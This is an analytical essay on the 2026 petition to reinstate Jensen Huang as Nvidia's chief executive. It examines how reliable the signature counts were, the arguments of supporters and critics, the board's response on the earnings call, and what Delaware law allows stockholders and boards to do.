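If each of the 81,893 signers had owned $10,000 of Nvidia stock, together they would have held about $820 million. That is less than 0.02% of the company at a market value of $5 trillion, which Nvidia first passed in October 2025. Their actual stake could have been much larger if they included a few big investors, but there was no way to tell from the website's counter.

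The "shareholder" label was also broad. Anyone can buy a share in a few minutes, and millions of people own a small amount of Nvidia stock through a pension or an index fund. Any of them could have honestly signed as a shareholder without ever having thought about who should run the company.

### Fake names and the campaign's moderation

As Pearl reported, Business Insider found signers who called themselves "Tim Cruise, Hollywood actor" and "Xi Jingping", a misspelling of the Chinese president's name.

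Jokes like these show that the website accepted made-up names and displayed them, at least for a while, but they don't show what proportion of the signatures was false. Joke names are the easiest fakes to find because jokers want people to notice them. A supporter who signed three times under ordinary names, or a student who claimed to be an Nvidia engineer, would have been much harder to spot.

The organizers responded on X that they were removing fake signatures with AI and by hand. This was sensible, and people trying to deceive the public would have been less likely to admit the problem. But neither a language model nor a volunteer can tell from a name and job title whether a "Senior Engineer, Nvidia" is real. Such moderation removes absurd entries but leaves believable fakes, so the list looks cleaner without necessarily being much more accurate. It can also delete real people with unusual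 names. Nobody seems to have published how many signatures the organizers removed, which would have given some indication of the scale of the problem.

The campaign also promised a way to confirm that self-described employees worked at Nvidia. The usual method is to email a link to each person's company address and count only those who click it. That would have worked technically, but Nvidia controls those mailboxes, and some employees might not have wanted a record there of their views on the board. The organizers could instead have asked a law firm or an auditor to check identities in confidence. EconoTimes reported that the website still described the affiliations as self-reported and unverified on 16 November.

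This left the employee figure more exposed to error than the total. Nvidia has only about 42,000 employees, and most signers did not work there, so even a small rate of false labels among them would noticeably inflate the employee count. For example, if the website had 179,000 signatures, including 9,000 from self-described employees, and 2% of the signers from outside Nvidia had chosen the employee label, about 3,500 of the 9,000 would be false. The remaining 5,500 would be 13% of the staff, not 21%.

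The 2% is invented, and the true rate could have been lower or higher. A supporter might have posed as an employee to strengthen the letter, and a critic might have posed as a ridiculous employee to discredit it.

Several news reports did not mention that it was uncertain how many signers were Nvidia employees. CBS News opened its article by stating that thousands of Nvidia employees had signed, and The New Indian Express stated as fact that 6,667 current employees had signed. EconoTimes, however, wrote that the counts "do not establish how many signers work for the company", and the organizers had put the same warning on their website.

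The total is more reliable. Even if half of the 185,000 signatures were false, an extraordinary rate, more than 90,000 people would still have signed within five days. There is no sign of fraud on that scale. It is reasonable to believe that the petition had a very large number of real supporters, probably including thousands of real employees.

### Why the count could not measure opinion

Even if every signature had been verified, the directors could not have learned from the count what most employees wanted. Signing was voluntary, and the website offered no way to register disagreement. People who did not sign might have opposed Huang's return, not cared, not heard of the letter, or preferred to stay out of it.

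The same number of signatures is possible at very different levels of support for Huang's return. For example, 9,000 genuine employee signatures could come from a workforce in which 30% of the staff (12,600 people) wanted him back and 71% of those supporters signed, or one in which 90% (37,800 people) wanted him back and 24% of them signed.

Supporters were probably more eager to speak up than opponents, so employees' eagerness is a poor guide to which of these cases is right. Supporters who signed were joining a popular campaign alongside famous people, while an employee who openly opposed Huang's return risked annoying colleagues and being in an awkward position if he came back, as he soon did. Some people may also have signed because their teammates had.

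Wired's reporting from inside the company has the same weakness. In the hours after the resignation, about two dozen employees, less than 0.1% of the staff, posted on LinkedIn in support of Huang, and Wired could not find any who had posted in favor of his departure. But people use LinkedIn under their own names and to look for jobs, so employees who welcomed his departure would be unlikely to say so there. The absence of such posts is therefore weak evidence that few employees felt that way.

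The comments on the internal suggestion-box post are better evidence than the petition in one respect, because commenters presumably needed access to Nvidia's systems and so almost all would have been real employees. Fathima Zahra H described the comments as largely supportive of Huang's return. But the 1,600 comments came from at most about 4% of the workforce, and less if some people commented more than once. Like the petition's signers, the commenters chose to take part, and they were responding to a post that invited the board to listen to staff. One employee told Wired that the wish for Huang's return was widespread, which may well have been right, but the employee could only speak from personal impressions.

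The count also doesn't show which of the letter's requests mattered most to signers. The letter asked for Huang's interim return, openness and a fair hearing, and people could only sign the whole letter. Someone who mainly wanted the board to explain itself counted the same as someone who wanted Huang back whatever the investigation found.

A verified list of employees would have given the directors a reliable minimum for Huang's support among staff. If 9,000 confirmed employees had signed, the board would have known that at least a fifth of the workforce was willing to back his return by name. That would have helped the board judge the risk of unrest or resignations, particularly if the list also showed the signers' teams. A few hundred chip designers might have worried the directors more than several thousand people in jobs that are easier to fill. The directors still would not have known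 the views of the other four-fifths.

To learn what the whole staff thought, the board would have needed a random survey. With a random sample of 1,000 employees who all answered, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way, which comes from this formula:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031$$

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the level of support at which uncertainty is greatest. If 60% of the sample had wanted Huang back, the true figure for all staff would very likely have been between 57% and 63%. A random sample of 1,000 employees would have been a far better guide to majority opinion than 9,000 volunteers, because the people with the strongest feelings could not have opted in.

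In a real survey, some employees would not have replied, and others would have doubted that their answers were secret, so an outside firm would have had to run it. The questions could also have been more precise than the petition, separating people who wanted Huang back at once from those who wanted him back only if the investigation cleared him.

The engineer who wrote the suggestion-box post had made a similar request, calling on the board to share its findings with employees and formally ask them about Huang "continuing as our CEO". Huang was gone before the board did either.

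For shareholders, the equivalent would have been a poll weighted by the number of shares each investor held. Nvidia could have done this by contacting its largest investors directly. A few dozen of them probably held far more of the company's stock than the petition's tens of thousands of self-described shareholders.

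## Why did supporters want Huang back, and why did others object?

Several prominent supporters of the petition gave their own reasons for wanting Huang back, in posts and in letters to Nvidia's directors. Some of these reasons had little to do with a fair hearing. The supporters argued that Huang held the company's supply chain together, that shareholders would suffer without him, and that the United States would fall behind in AI. Opponents included Nvidia employees, journalists, management scholars and members of Congress.

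### Fairness, proportion and Huang's value

Fairness was the campaign's main argument, so it presumably motivated many signers, but it is hard to show that it motivated any particular one. Inquisitr lists Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, as a signer but doesn't give his reasons. He may well have cared most about due process, but he could also have signed because he feared that turmoil at Nvidia would hurt the start-ups he funds.

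Some supporters thought the penalty was too harsh, regardless of the procedure. George and his co-authors quote an unnamed technology figure who wrote that Nvidia would be wrong to fire Huang, since his infidelity was "between him, his wife, and a reprimand from the board". The argument is reasonably strong for an affair with someone outside the company, but much weaker for an affair with an employee, which is also the employer's business.

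Others said Nvidia couldn't do without him. According to Inquisitr, The New York Times reported that Huang's billionaire peers called him irreplaceable, online and in messages to the directors, and blamed the board for giving in to pressure. Supporters also warned that his departure would set the United States back in the AI race. Nvidia has an estimated 90% of the market for advanced AI chips, so serious trouble there would affect almost every American AI company.

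TechCrunch, also cited by Inquisitr, reported an expectation that Huang's exit would leave the AI industry short of funding. Nvidia invests in the industry as well as supplying it. *YouTube Research* (bsbarkur, 2026), notes on an interview Huang gave in April, lists about $2 billion that Nvidia had reportedly invested in the cloud company CoreWeave, and a $6.3 billion "backstop", a promise to make up revenue if CoreWeave can't find enough customers. The notes also mention up to $100 billion for OpenAI, which Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. A more cautious chief executive might have spent less on such deals, but any successor would have wanted to sell chips, and the deals help Nvidia do that.

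Bloomberg journalists took the other side in a podcast on 13 November, arguing that Nvidia's chips, its queue of customers and CUDA, its software for running programs on its GPUs, would all outlast Huang, according to a summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia After Jensen Huang* (2026). Stock analysts had not downgraded the company, but they had had only a day to react, so this is modest evidence against the claim that Huang was "irreplaceable".

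Supporters didn't need that word. They could have made the weaker claim that Nvidia would do noticeably worse under anyone else for a year or two, which is plausible for a company that one man had run for 33 years. But for the argument about American AI to hold, Nvidia would have to falter badly enough to slow its customers, and those customers would have to be unable to buy enough chips elsewhere. None of the supporters seems to have shown that losing Huang would do that much damage.

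### Musk's claim about handshake deals

Elon Musk gave no reason in his post of 13 November, which The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk, tech leaders sign petition to reinstate Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes in full. AsiaOne's *Musk says Nvidia will lose 'critical' deals without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports the explanation he gave the next day. Musk wrote that Huang had run Nvidia's supply chain brilliantly, but that many of the deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that at least some of them would be lost without him.

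Musk didn't say which deals he meant. The phrase "supply chain" suggests agreements with Nvidia's suppliers, such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Pearl thought Musk was worried about losing scarce supplies that Huang had promised him. If Nvidia lost its suppliers' goodwill, it might make fewer chips, which would hurt both shareholders and customers. If only Huang's promises to customers lapsed, Nvidia would make just as many chips but sell some to different buyers, which might hurt Musk but probably not Nvidia's shareholders.

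Some evidence supports the supplier version, most of it from Huang himself. In the April interview he said that Nvidia had worked with TSMC for 30 years without a legal contract, and that he had sometimes got a better deal and sometimes a worse one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chose TSMC in 1996 for Trust Beyond Manufacturing Terms* (2026) reports that in October, a month before he resigned, he said the decision was "about who you're choosing to work with" and that he chose TSMC because he trusted it to help with problems that no contract could foresee.

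Huang also tried to influence suppliers in public. In *Jensen Huang – Will Nvidia's moat persist?*, a transcript of the April interview, he explains that his keynote speeches can be "a little torturous" because he uses them to teach the whole supply chain what is coming, when and on what scale. A supplier that believes him will build capacity before the orders arrive. Bloomberg's Seoul bureau reported that Huang personally handled Nvidia's relationships with Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory chip makers.

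Huang had described one very large informal arrangement, and reporters had described close personal ties with other suppliers, but nobody seems to have documented the deals Musk was talking about. Musk named no supplier, gave no amounts and didn't explain how he knew. Not everything can have rested on handshakes, since Nvidia's securities filings list tens of billions of dollars in purchase commitments to suppliers. According to EconoTimes's paraphrase, Huang compared the partnership with TSMC to the way employees keep choosing to stay at a company "alongside formal agreements".

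There is less evidence for the customer version. In April, Huang said that when chips were scarce, Nvidia filled purchase orders in the order they arrived and did not favor the highest bidder. If two customers were otherwise equal, he said, the one whose data center was ready came first. Purchase orders are written, so a customer in that queue wouldn't need a private promise. If Musk did have one, Huang's description of the queue was incomplete.

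Suppliers probably would not have left Nvidia over the change of leader. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, first won Huang's trust in the 1990s, and the two companies kept working together after Chang retired in 2018, so at least one such relationship has survived the departure of one of the two people who began it. Suppliers also valued Nvidia's large orders, which would not have changed overnight. They were more likely to use Huang's absence to ask for higher prices, since an unwritten price is hard to enforce. Huang returned after eleven days, too soon to show how suppliers would have responded.

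Bilanz's *Die Gefahr von Jensen Huangs Handschlagabkommen bei Nvidia* (2026), a German translation of a column by Tim Higgins of the Wall Street Journal, calls the handshake agreements the biggest worry for investors, ahead of the affairs, the suspected espionage and the prospect of Huang's return. The concern is understandable, because if Musk was right, one of the world's most valuable companies depended for its supplies on the health, memory and goodwill of a 63-year-old man, and the directors had let this continue.

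Unwritten deals aren't necessarily negligent. Demand for chips changes quickly, and a company that has signed for fixed volumes can end up with stock it can't sell, while partners who trust each other can adjust. The failure would be having nobody else at Nvidia who could maintain those relationships.

Musk's claim was therefore a better reason to seek Huang's help than to make him chief executive again. Huang could have spent several months as an adviser, introducing Colette Kress or a permanent successor to his contacts and getting the most important terms written down. If he returned to his old job, Nvidia would face the same problem the next time he left.

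### Supporters with something to gain

Musk had a direct interest in Nvidia's supply because SpaceX and Tesla buy many of its chips. The chief executives of Replit and Cohere also signed, and their companies need computing power to run the AI products they sell. Gavin Baker's investment firm owned Nvidia stock. Higgins suggested that Huang's influential backers were acting partly out of loyalty to someone who could once decide how fast their companies grew, and partly to protect special arrangements with him. Musk's own post makes this plausible in his case, but it is a guess about the others.

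A person can have a selfish reason for saying something true. Readers can therefore judge the argument that directors should hear an executive out before replacing him on its merits, whether it comes from a billionaire customer or a retired teacher.

Musk's claim about handshakes is different because it is factual and outsiders couldn't check it. They had to rely on his word, so his interest in the outcome is a good reason to ask for names, amounts or a supplier's confirmation. That interest doesn't prove he was wrong, and a large customer may know more than most people about how Nvidia arranges its supplies.

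Customers also had a motive to sign even if they doubted Huang, because he might come back and they would then need chips from him. Their support is therefore weaker evidence of his merits than support from people who had no business with Nvidia.

His opponents' claims need checking too, because short sellers have an interest in bad news about Nvidia and a politician can win attention by attacking a famous company. Some of these claims hold up well.

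### The Gerstner–Baker letter

Two investors asked for less than the petitioners did. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open* (2026) reports that Brad Gerstner, chief executive of Altimeter Capital Management, and Baker, managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, wrote to the board on 13 November. Gerstner posted the letter on X the same day.

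They asked for a "slow, measured, and deliberate process" to settle Nvidia's future leadership, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. They wanted the directors not to rush a replacement before all the facts were known, which they said would harm shareholders, and to keep every option open, including "the potential return of Jensen Huang". Gerstner described these as the minimum standards the board owed shareholders.

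The petitioners wanted Huang in charge during the investigation, while Gerstner and Baker only wanted the board not to rule him out. The board could have met the two investors' request by leaving Kress in place for several months, waiting for Joon Kim's findings and then choosing someone else. That could have satisfied the petitioners only if the board also showed why Nvidia was better off without Huang.

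The investors' request was easier to defend because it was weaker. It kept Huang away from Kim's potential witnesses without ruling out his return. But suppliers and customers would have had to deal with an interim chief executive who was also the finance chief and might be gone by spring. Outside candidates might have hesitated to apply for a job that the founder could reclaim. The Bloomberg podcast had already mentioned Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, as a possible successor.

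Baker also signed the petition, according to the campaign's website. The two requests are compatible, since anyone who wants Huang back immediately also wants the board to keep that possibility open. But at least one of the letter's two signers hoped for more than it requested, so it would be a mistake to read the letter as coming from neutral shareholders who only wanted a careful search.

The two firms had disclosed a combined $2.13 billion of Nvidia stock as of 30 June, and Nvidia was Altimeter's largest disclosed holding. Their combined stake was about 0.04% of a company worth $5 trillion, too little to threaten the directors with a vote, although CNBC called the firms major shareholders. But the board knew exactly who had written the letter and roughly what they owned, which gave it an advantage over the petition.

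### Employees who did not want him back

Some Nvidia employees opposed Huang's return, and a few told their colleagues so before the board had decided. A Tom's Hardware headline of 15 November said that not all employees supported it. Landymore (2026) has the fullest set of their comments, in an openly hostile article that draws on reporting by Wired and Yahoo Finance.

One employee wrote on an internal platform that everyone agreed mistakes had been made, and that "the question is what we are ready to forgive". They also doubted they would be comfortable at a company that didn't treat such affairs extremely seriously. Another wrote that if Huang returned, "I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again". The joke had a serious complaint behind it, since a company can hardly ask junior staff to follow a code of conduct that its chief executive can break and keep his job.

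After Huang was reinstated, an anonymous engineer raised a more practical objection that went beyond the affairs. The engineer told Yahoo Finance that Nvidia had already suffered the damage of losing Huang, and its staff still had to work for an unpleasant boss. "This is the worst outcome," the engineer said. The New York Times had reported that Huang could be charming but liked to motivate employees by humiliating them.

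Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader at Nvidia, wrote on LinkedIn under his own name that he had mixed feelings about Huang's return. He said some people thought Huang's contributions were so extraordinary that he deserved another chance, while others feared the precedent of making exceptions for powerful leaders. "I don't have a clear answer," he wrote. His post is unusual because he had something to lose whatever the board decided.

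Huang's supporters could argue that they outnumbered his critics. The internal suggestion-box post in his favor had attracted more than 1,600 comments, and when he returned on 23 November, hundreds of employees filled several floors of the headquarters to applaud him and chant his name. Freedman (2026), in *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ*, reported both the cheering and the discontent.

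The crowd shows that Huang had many enthusiastic supporters, but employees who were unhappy about his return had little reason to join it. Wired found it hard to tell how common the opposition was, partly because Nvidia describes itself as "one team" and a big family, which discourages people from questioning its leader. Critics were still speaking on 1 December. Kabas interviewed employees for *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say*, and they also described his political shift toward President Trump. These employees are a handful of people in a workforce of 42,000.

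### Relationships with staff

Bloomberg's Ian King said on the podcast that the board had no choice once one of the affairs involved an employee. George and his co-authors agreed. They argued that an affair with a direct subordinate puts the subordinate in a compromised position, damages morale among colleagues and makes people wonder who earned a promotion on merit. They also pointed to Mark Hurd, whom Hewlett-Packard's board removed in 2010 over expense reports that concealed a personal relationship with a contractor. They said they knew the case firsthand and thought the board had been right.

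These critics had supported Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, whose board dismissed him in 2023 and took him back within days, and Steve Jobs's return to Apple. They thought Huang's case was different because of his conduct.

The objection became more general after Huang returned. NPR's *For workplace culture champions, Jensen Huang's return is 'unfathomable'* (2026) reported the reaction of people who had worked to promote diversity and inclusion in Silicon Valley. Some thought Nvidia had sent the message that only money matters.

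Supporters had two replies. The first was to call for a reprimand, since a board can punish someone without ending his career. Nvidia could have cut his pay, taken away his say over the careers of the employees concerned, or appointed someone else to handle complaints about him. The second was that his contributions were exceptional, a view that Sequeira described without endorsing. Supporters who argued this openly weighed his contributions against his conduct, but in doing so they conceded the critics' point about a double standard.

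This was the opponents' best argument because it didn't depend on secret intelligence, and Huang later acknowledged to staff that he had broken the code of conduct. Supporters could still dispute the penalty, but they couldn't reasonably say that the directors had no grounds to impose one.

### Credibility over China and the security risk

On 11 November, the day before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, an Economist editorial called for him to go. It was not a response to the petition, but its reasoning also applied to reinstating him. A Bloomberg opinion column two days earlier had focused on China. Pearl, summarizing this kind of commentary, explains that Nvidia's chief executive effectively controls the supply of AI chips and helps shape American policy on selling them to China. Commentators argued that officials could no longer trust what Huang told them about China after he admitted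 to an affair he had earlier denied.

The best answer, as with Musk, is to separate Huang's arguments from his assurances. People could assess his case for selling chips to China using evidence about Chinese competitors and American security, and an affair doesn't make that case wrong. But officials often have to take a chief executive's word that a customer is harmless or that the company checks where its chips go, and Huang had given a misleading answer about exactly this kind of relationship. The columnists were right about his assurances, though their conclusion goes too far if it covers everything he had said about export policy.

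Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who has led the House select committee on China, told CBS News that it was "outrageous" not to see the affair as a national security risk. The petition's organizers argued that nobody had publicly shown Alice Huang to be a spy, and Nvidia's board had said it had no reason to believe that secrets were compromised. Neither point fully answers Moolenaar's objection, because a hidden relationship can create a risk by leaving a person open to pressure, even if no harm has followed.

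Senator Elizabeth Warren cared more about getting answers than about who ran Nvidia. On the day the company announced Huang's resignation, she wrote that it did not absolve him, other executives or Nvidia of responsibility for endangering national security or for possible violations of the law. "They still owe Congress answers," she added, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Warren Says Jensen Huang's Resignation Doesn't End Congressional Scrutiny of Nvidia* (2026). Huang's supporters could accept that demand, since he could testify just as easily if he were chief executive again.

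George and his co-authors thought the export controls mattered more than the affairs. They quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had accused Nvidia of a "culture of noncompliance" with the controls, and gave evidence that restricted chips had reached China. The most direct evidence is in documents that Bloomberg reviewed, which show that a company founded by Alice Huang had told a credit registry run by China's central bank that it held servers with banned Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center. Some of them had first gone to an official Nvidia cloud partner in Singapore.

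This is considerably stronger evidence than the customs records, which traced Megaspeed's hardware only as far as Malaysia. A borrower might exaggerate its assets, but this would be an odd claim to invent, and the documents concern a specific place and specific chip models. George and his co-authors also cited shipment records, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, that linked Megaspeed to nearly $12 billion in chip orders for Chinese buyers.

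Megaspeed denied the reports about it, and none of this evidence establishes that Jensen Huang knew where the chips had gone. But the objection doesn't depend on his knowing, because a chief executive is responsible for whether his company checks its customers, and Huang had been in charge throughout. The chips in Shanghai also weaken the claim that America needed him to stay ahead of China, since they got there while he was running Nvidia.

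Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote on 12 November that the real scandal had almost nothing to do with sex and came from Silicon Valley's cult of the founder. Five days later, in *Jensen wants to come back*, Newton (2026) noted that Huang was getting a frosty reception from fellow chief executives and his own board, and commented, "Good." The famous names on the petition made the industry look more united behind Huang than it was.

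## What weight did the board give the petition in mid-November?

By the weekend of 14 November, Nvidia's directors could read both the petition and the objections to it in the news. Evertiq reported that the company had not commented on the petition as of Sunday evening. On Tuesday 17 November, the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. None of his remarks quoted in news reports mentioned the petition.

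### Huang offers to return

On Monday 16 November, TechRadar relayed a report that Huang might be considering a return. The same day, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the board was not considering his return and was focusing on its national security investigation (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored' to return as CEO*).

Huang offered to return anyway in a post on X late on Tuesday morning, his first public statement since resigning. He wrote that he had seen "an outpouring of calls" for his return from employees, investors, business partners and customers. He said he would be honored to come back if the board decided it was in the "best interest of our shareholders, our employees, the company, and America".

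Huang listed much the same people as the petition's organizers claimed to represent, but he asked for less. The organizers wanted the directors to reinstate him unless there was "compelling evidence" that his departure served Nvidia, a phrase quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang left the directors to decide whether his return would serve Nvidia, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted him back.

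In the published passages he also didn't complain of unfair treatment. "I created problems for the Board that I deeply regret," he wrote, and he promised to cooperate with the investigation. He had reason to be polite to people he was asking for a job, so we can infer little from his tone about what he thought of the process. Still, the organizers were claiming he had been treated unjustly when he had not said so publicly.

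The directors seem to have made up their minds before he posted. CBS News' *Jensen Huang breaks silence after resigning from Nvidia* cited a source directly familiar with their thinking, who said they did not want Huang back as chief executive or in any other role. If the source was right, they had also rejected compromises such as making him an adviser who could pass on his relationships with suppliers. The source was anonymous, but what Jones said that afternoon was consistent with this account and CNBC's.

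CBS News reported more than 190,000 signatures that morning, compared with the 185,000 IBTimes UK had reported earlier the same day. This makes the later figure of close to 200,000 easier to believe.

### What Jones said on the earnings call

Nvidia published its quarterly results that afternoon and then held a conference call for stock analysts. The written results mentioned neither Huang's departure nor his possible return, according to The Straits Times. Jones addressed both at the start of the call, before handing over to Colette Kress, the interim CEO.

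Jones said the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He also gave the first official explanation for the resignation, since Nvidia's filing and press release had offered none. Jones said Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after the disclosure of private behavior that was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct" and its wider culture. *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes both phrases.

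The organizers had written that suspicion or association alone was not enough to end Huang's leadership. In his short explanation, Jones cited neither. He pointed to Huang's own conduct, which the organizers had hardly tried to defend. He didn't say which behavior he meant or who had disclosed it. He also said the resignation came after the disclosure, which is a little weaker than saying the disclosure caused it.

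Jones's word "voluntarily" is harder to accept, because several news organizations had reported that the directors met to consider removing Huang and left him no real choice. The word may just be how a company's lawyers describe any resignation. It was also the closest Jones came to contradicting the open letter, in which the organizers wrote that Huang "was removed without meaningful due process".

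Jones then refused to take questions about the resignation or the investigation. He said he would comment further when appropriate, according to *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*, an AFP report in Gulf News.

Jones's phrase "does not intend" did not permanently rule out Huang's return. It described the board's plans that afternoon, and directors can change their plans. Several headlines used the stronger "will not", which the board had not said. The Straits Times was more careful and wrote that Jones had put the matter to rest "for now".

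But a listener would reasonably have concluded from the rest of Jones's remarks that Huang was not coming back. The board had hired a search firm and would consider candidates from inside and outside Nvidia. It wanted a permanent chief executive "as quickly as possible", but only once it had found exactly the right person. Jones did not list Huang as a possibility or suggest waiting for the investigation to finish.

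Jones also linked the search to national security, saying that the new chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully". The directors had plenty of reasons to worry about Washington that week:

- On Sunday the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called for a clear-out of Nvidia's management.
- On Monday the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore company where Alice Huang had worked.
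- On Tuesday the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was opening a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

President Trump, however, had said on Monday that he "would certainly not mind" if Huang were reinstated, so the directors had no single government position to follow. On Tuesday they created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, which suggests they were more concerned with regulators and prosecutors than with the petition. They may also have been following legal advice, since any public comment on Huang could later be cited in a lawsuit.

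### What the analysts asked

Eight analysts each asked a question. According to Lichtenberg, none challenged Jones's refusal to discuss Huang or asked about Megaspeed. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest, with a question about keeping talented staff and the change of leadership.

Kress replied that "there are diverse opinions" among employees, but that the business was running as usual. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), she added that staff were "committed to doing their life's work" at Nvidia. Her answer was the closest any Nvidia executive came on the call to acknowledging the campaign. It accurately described a workforce in which thousands had apparently signed and others were dreading Huang's return, but investors could not tell from it how many people held each opinion or whether anyone was thinking of leaving.

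She was more emphatic about Nvidia's business partners. She said customers, suppliers and partners were "all 100% behind us", and leaders of TSMC were visiting the company's offices that week. Nvidia's supply agreements ran through the end of the decade.

The long agreements Kress described are some evidence against Elon Musk's warning that Nvidia would lose deals that rested on a handshake with Huang. But she didn't say how many of them were in writing, and an interim chief executive was unlikely to tell investors that suppliers were wavering. "100%" was an exaggeration, because several of Nvidia's customers had signed a public demand for Huang's return. They could have wanted him back and still supported the company, but they were plainly unhappy with its directors.

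The results also gave the board some grounds to refuse the petition. Revenue reached $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to NVIDIA, and management raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Kerravala points out that the quarter ended before Huang left, so its results can't show how Nvidia would do without him. He reasonably puts more weight on the forecast, but most of the products and orders behind it also dated from Huang's time, and Kress had a strong incentive to sound confident.

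Nvidia's shares rose about 3% to 5% after the call, depending on when reporters checked. The rise makes it unlikely that most investors regarded Huang's absence as a disaster, which is what the directors would have feared most. It doesn't prove that investors welcomed the refusal, because they were also reacting to excellent results.

### Did the board receive the letter?

The organizers addressed the letter to the board and published it on a website, but no report describes them delivering it, and neither Nvidia nor any director publicly confirmed receiving it. By contrast, the investors Brad Gerstner and Gavin Baker wrote to the board directly.

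The directors still almost certainly knew about the petition. It had been international news for four days, Huang had referred to the calls for his return in his post, and reporters were contacting people close to the board for stories that featured the petition heavily. Someone very likely mentioned it as the board prepared for the most closely watched earnings call of the year. But nobody has reported that the directors discussed the letter at a meeting, read its four requests or asked how many of the employee signatures were real.

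### Did the board answer it?

The board never replied to the organizers, as far as anyone has reported. Jones did respond to some of what they had asked for, whether or not he had the letter in mind. This is how the board's public position compared with the letter's requests by 18 November:

| Request in the letter | The board's public position |
|---|---|
| Reinstate Huang during the investigation, unless his absence serves Nvidia | Did not intend to reinstate him; published no evidence about what served Nvidia |
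| Disclose the investigation's scope, independence and timeline | Had named the lawyer, Joon Kim, and the type of committee overseeing him before the letter appeared; gave no timeline |
| Let Huang respond before a final decision | Treated the resignation as final and began looking for a successor |
| Explain the board's concerns and the evidence behind them | Cited his personal behavior in general terms; published no evidence |

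The organizers made the most progress on their last request: the directors went from giving no explanation to giving a brief one. The petition may have contributed to that, but investors, journalists and members of Congress also wanted to know why the head of such a valuable company had left, and Jones could hardly have opened the call without saying something about it.

### Did the petition change the board's decision?

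There is no sign that the board had given the petition any weight by 18 November. On 12 November, before the petition was online, the directors had begun searching for a new chief executive. Sources described the same position on 16 November and on the morning of 17 November, and Jones confirmed it that afternoon. The petition had meanwhile gathered more than 190,000 signatures.

This is good evidence that the count alone did not persuade the directors in those five days, but weaker evidence that they gave the petition no weight. They might have taken the risk of angering staff seriously and still decided that federal investigations and the code of conduct mattered more. They might also have started to disagree in private. They accepted Huang's resignation unanimously, but that doesn't show how strongly each director felt the following week, and outsiders would need the board's minutes or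 a director's account to find out. The board reversed its position on 23 November, but by then other pressures had had more time to influence the directors.

### Why a petition doesn't bind a board

Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The board also appoints officers such as the chief executive, usually under the company's bylaws. Employees, customers and the public have no vote on the appointment, and stockholders have only an indirect one, because they elect the directors.

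The directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. They would neglect these duties if they did whatever the most popular petition asked. In a 1989 case over Time's merger with Warner, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors running a company are not obliged to follow even the wishes of a majority of its shares.

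The same duties gave the directors a reason to pay attention to the letter. If thousands of engineers were upset enough to leave, that would hurt Nvidia and therefore its stockholders, and a careful board would want to know. The law allowed the directors to treat the petition as information about morale, customers or investors, but they had to judge how reliable it was. The campaign made this harder by not verifying its employee signatures, including those behind its claim that 18% of the staff had signed.

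A signature on the website also carried no voting power. A stockholder who wants someone else to vote their shares has to grant a proxy, a formal authorization for a particular meeting. None of the roughly 94,000 signers who called themselves shareholders had granted one, so the organizers could not have voted their shares.

### What stockholders could have done instead

Stockholders who wanted Huang back had stronger options than the petition, though most were slow. The simplest was to vote against the directors, who stand for election every year, at the next annual meeting. But Nvidia normally holds that meeting in early summer, about seven months after Huang resigned. Stockholders could also have nominated their own candidates, which requires an expensive campaign for votes.

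A special meeting could have come sooner. Under Delaware law, each company's charter or bylaws determine whether stockholders can call one and how many shares they need. Large companies that allow it often set the threshold between 10% and 25%, and some also require stockholders to have owned the shares for a year.

Even 10% would have been far out of reach for ordinary signers. At $163 a share, the price after the earnings call, Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion, so a tenth of it was about $400 billion. The 94,000 self-described shareholders would each have needed more than $4 million of stock. Huang was much better placed, with more than 3% of the company in 2025, as were the index fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, which together held more than 15% that year. A private call from either firm would probably have worried the directors more than the whole petition.

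If stockholders had got their meeting, they could have removed directors with a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, but they could not have appointed Huang themselves. They would have needed new directors willing to appoint him, and those directors would have owed the same duties as the old ones. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a meeting, and gathering votes in a company this size takes much longer. Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders of a Delaware company can act by written consent without a meeting, but they need as many votes as they would at a meeting where every share was voted.

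A lawsuit would have been a poor way to get Huang reinstated. In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, typically accusing directors of breaching their duties. The stockholder must normally ask the board to act first, or show why its members couldn't consider the request fairly. Under the business judgment rule, judges also presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith. A plaintiff could rebut this by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent. But directors could easily defend replacing a chief executive who had broken the code of conduct. Even a judge who found fault with them would be very unlikely to order them to employ a particular person.

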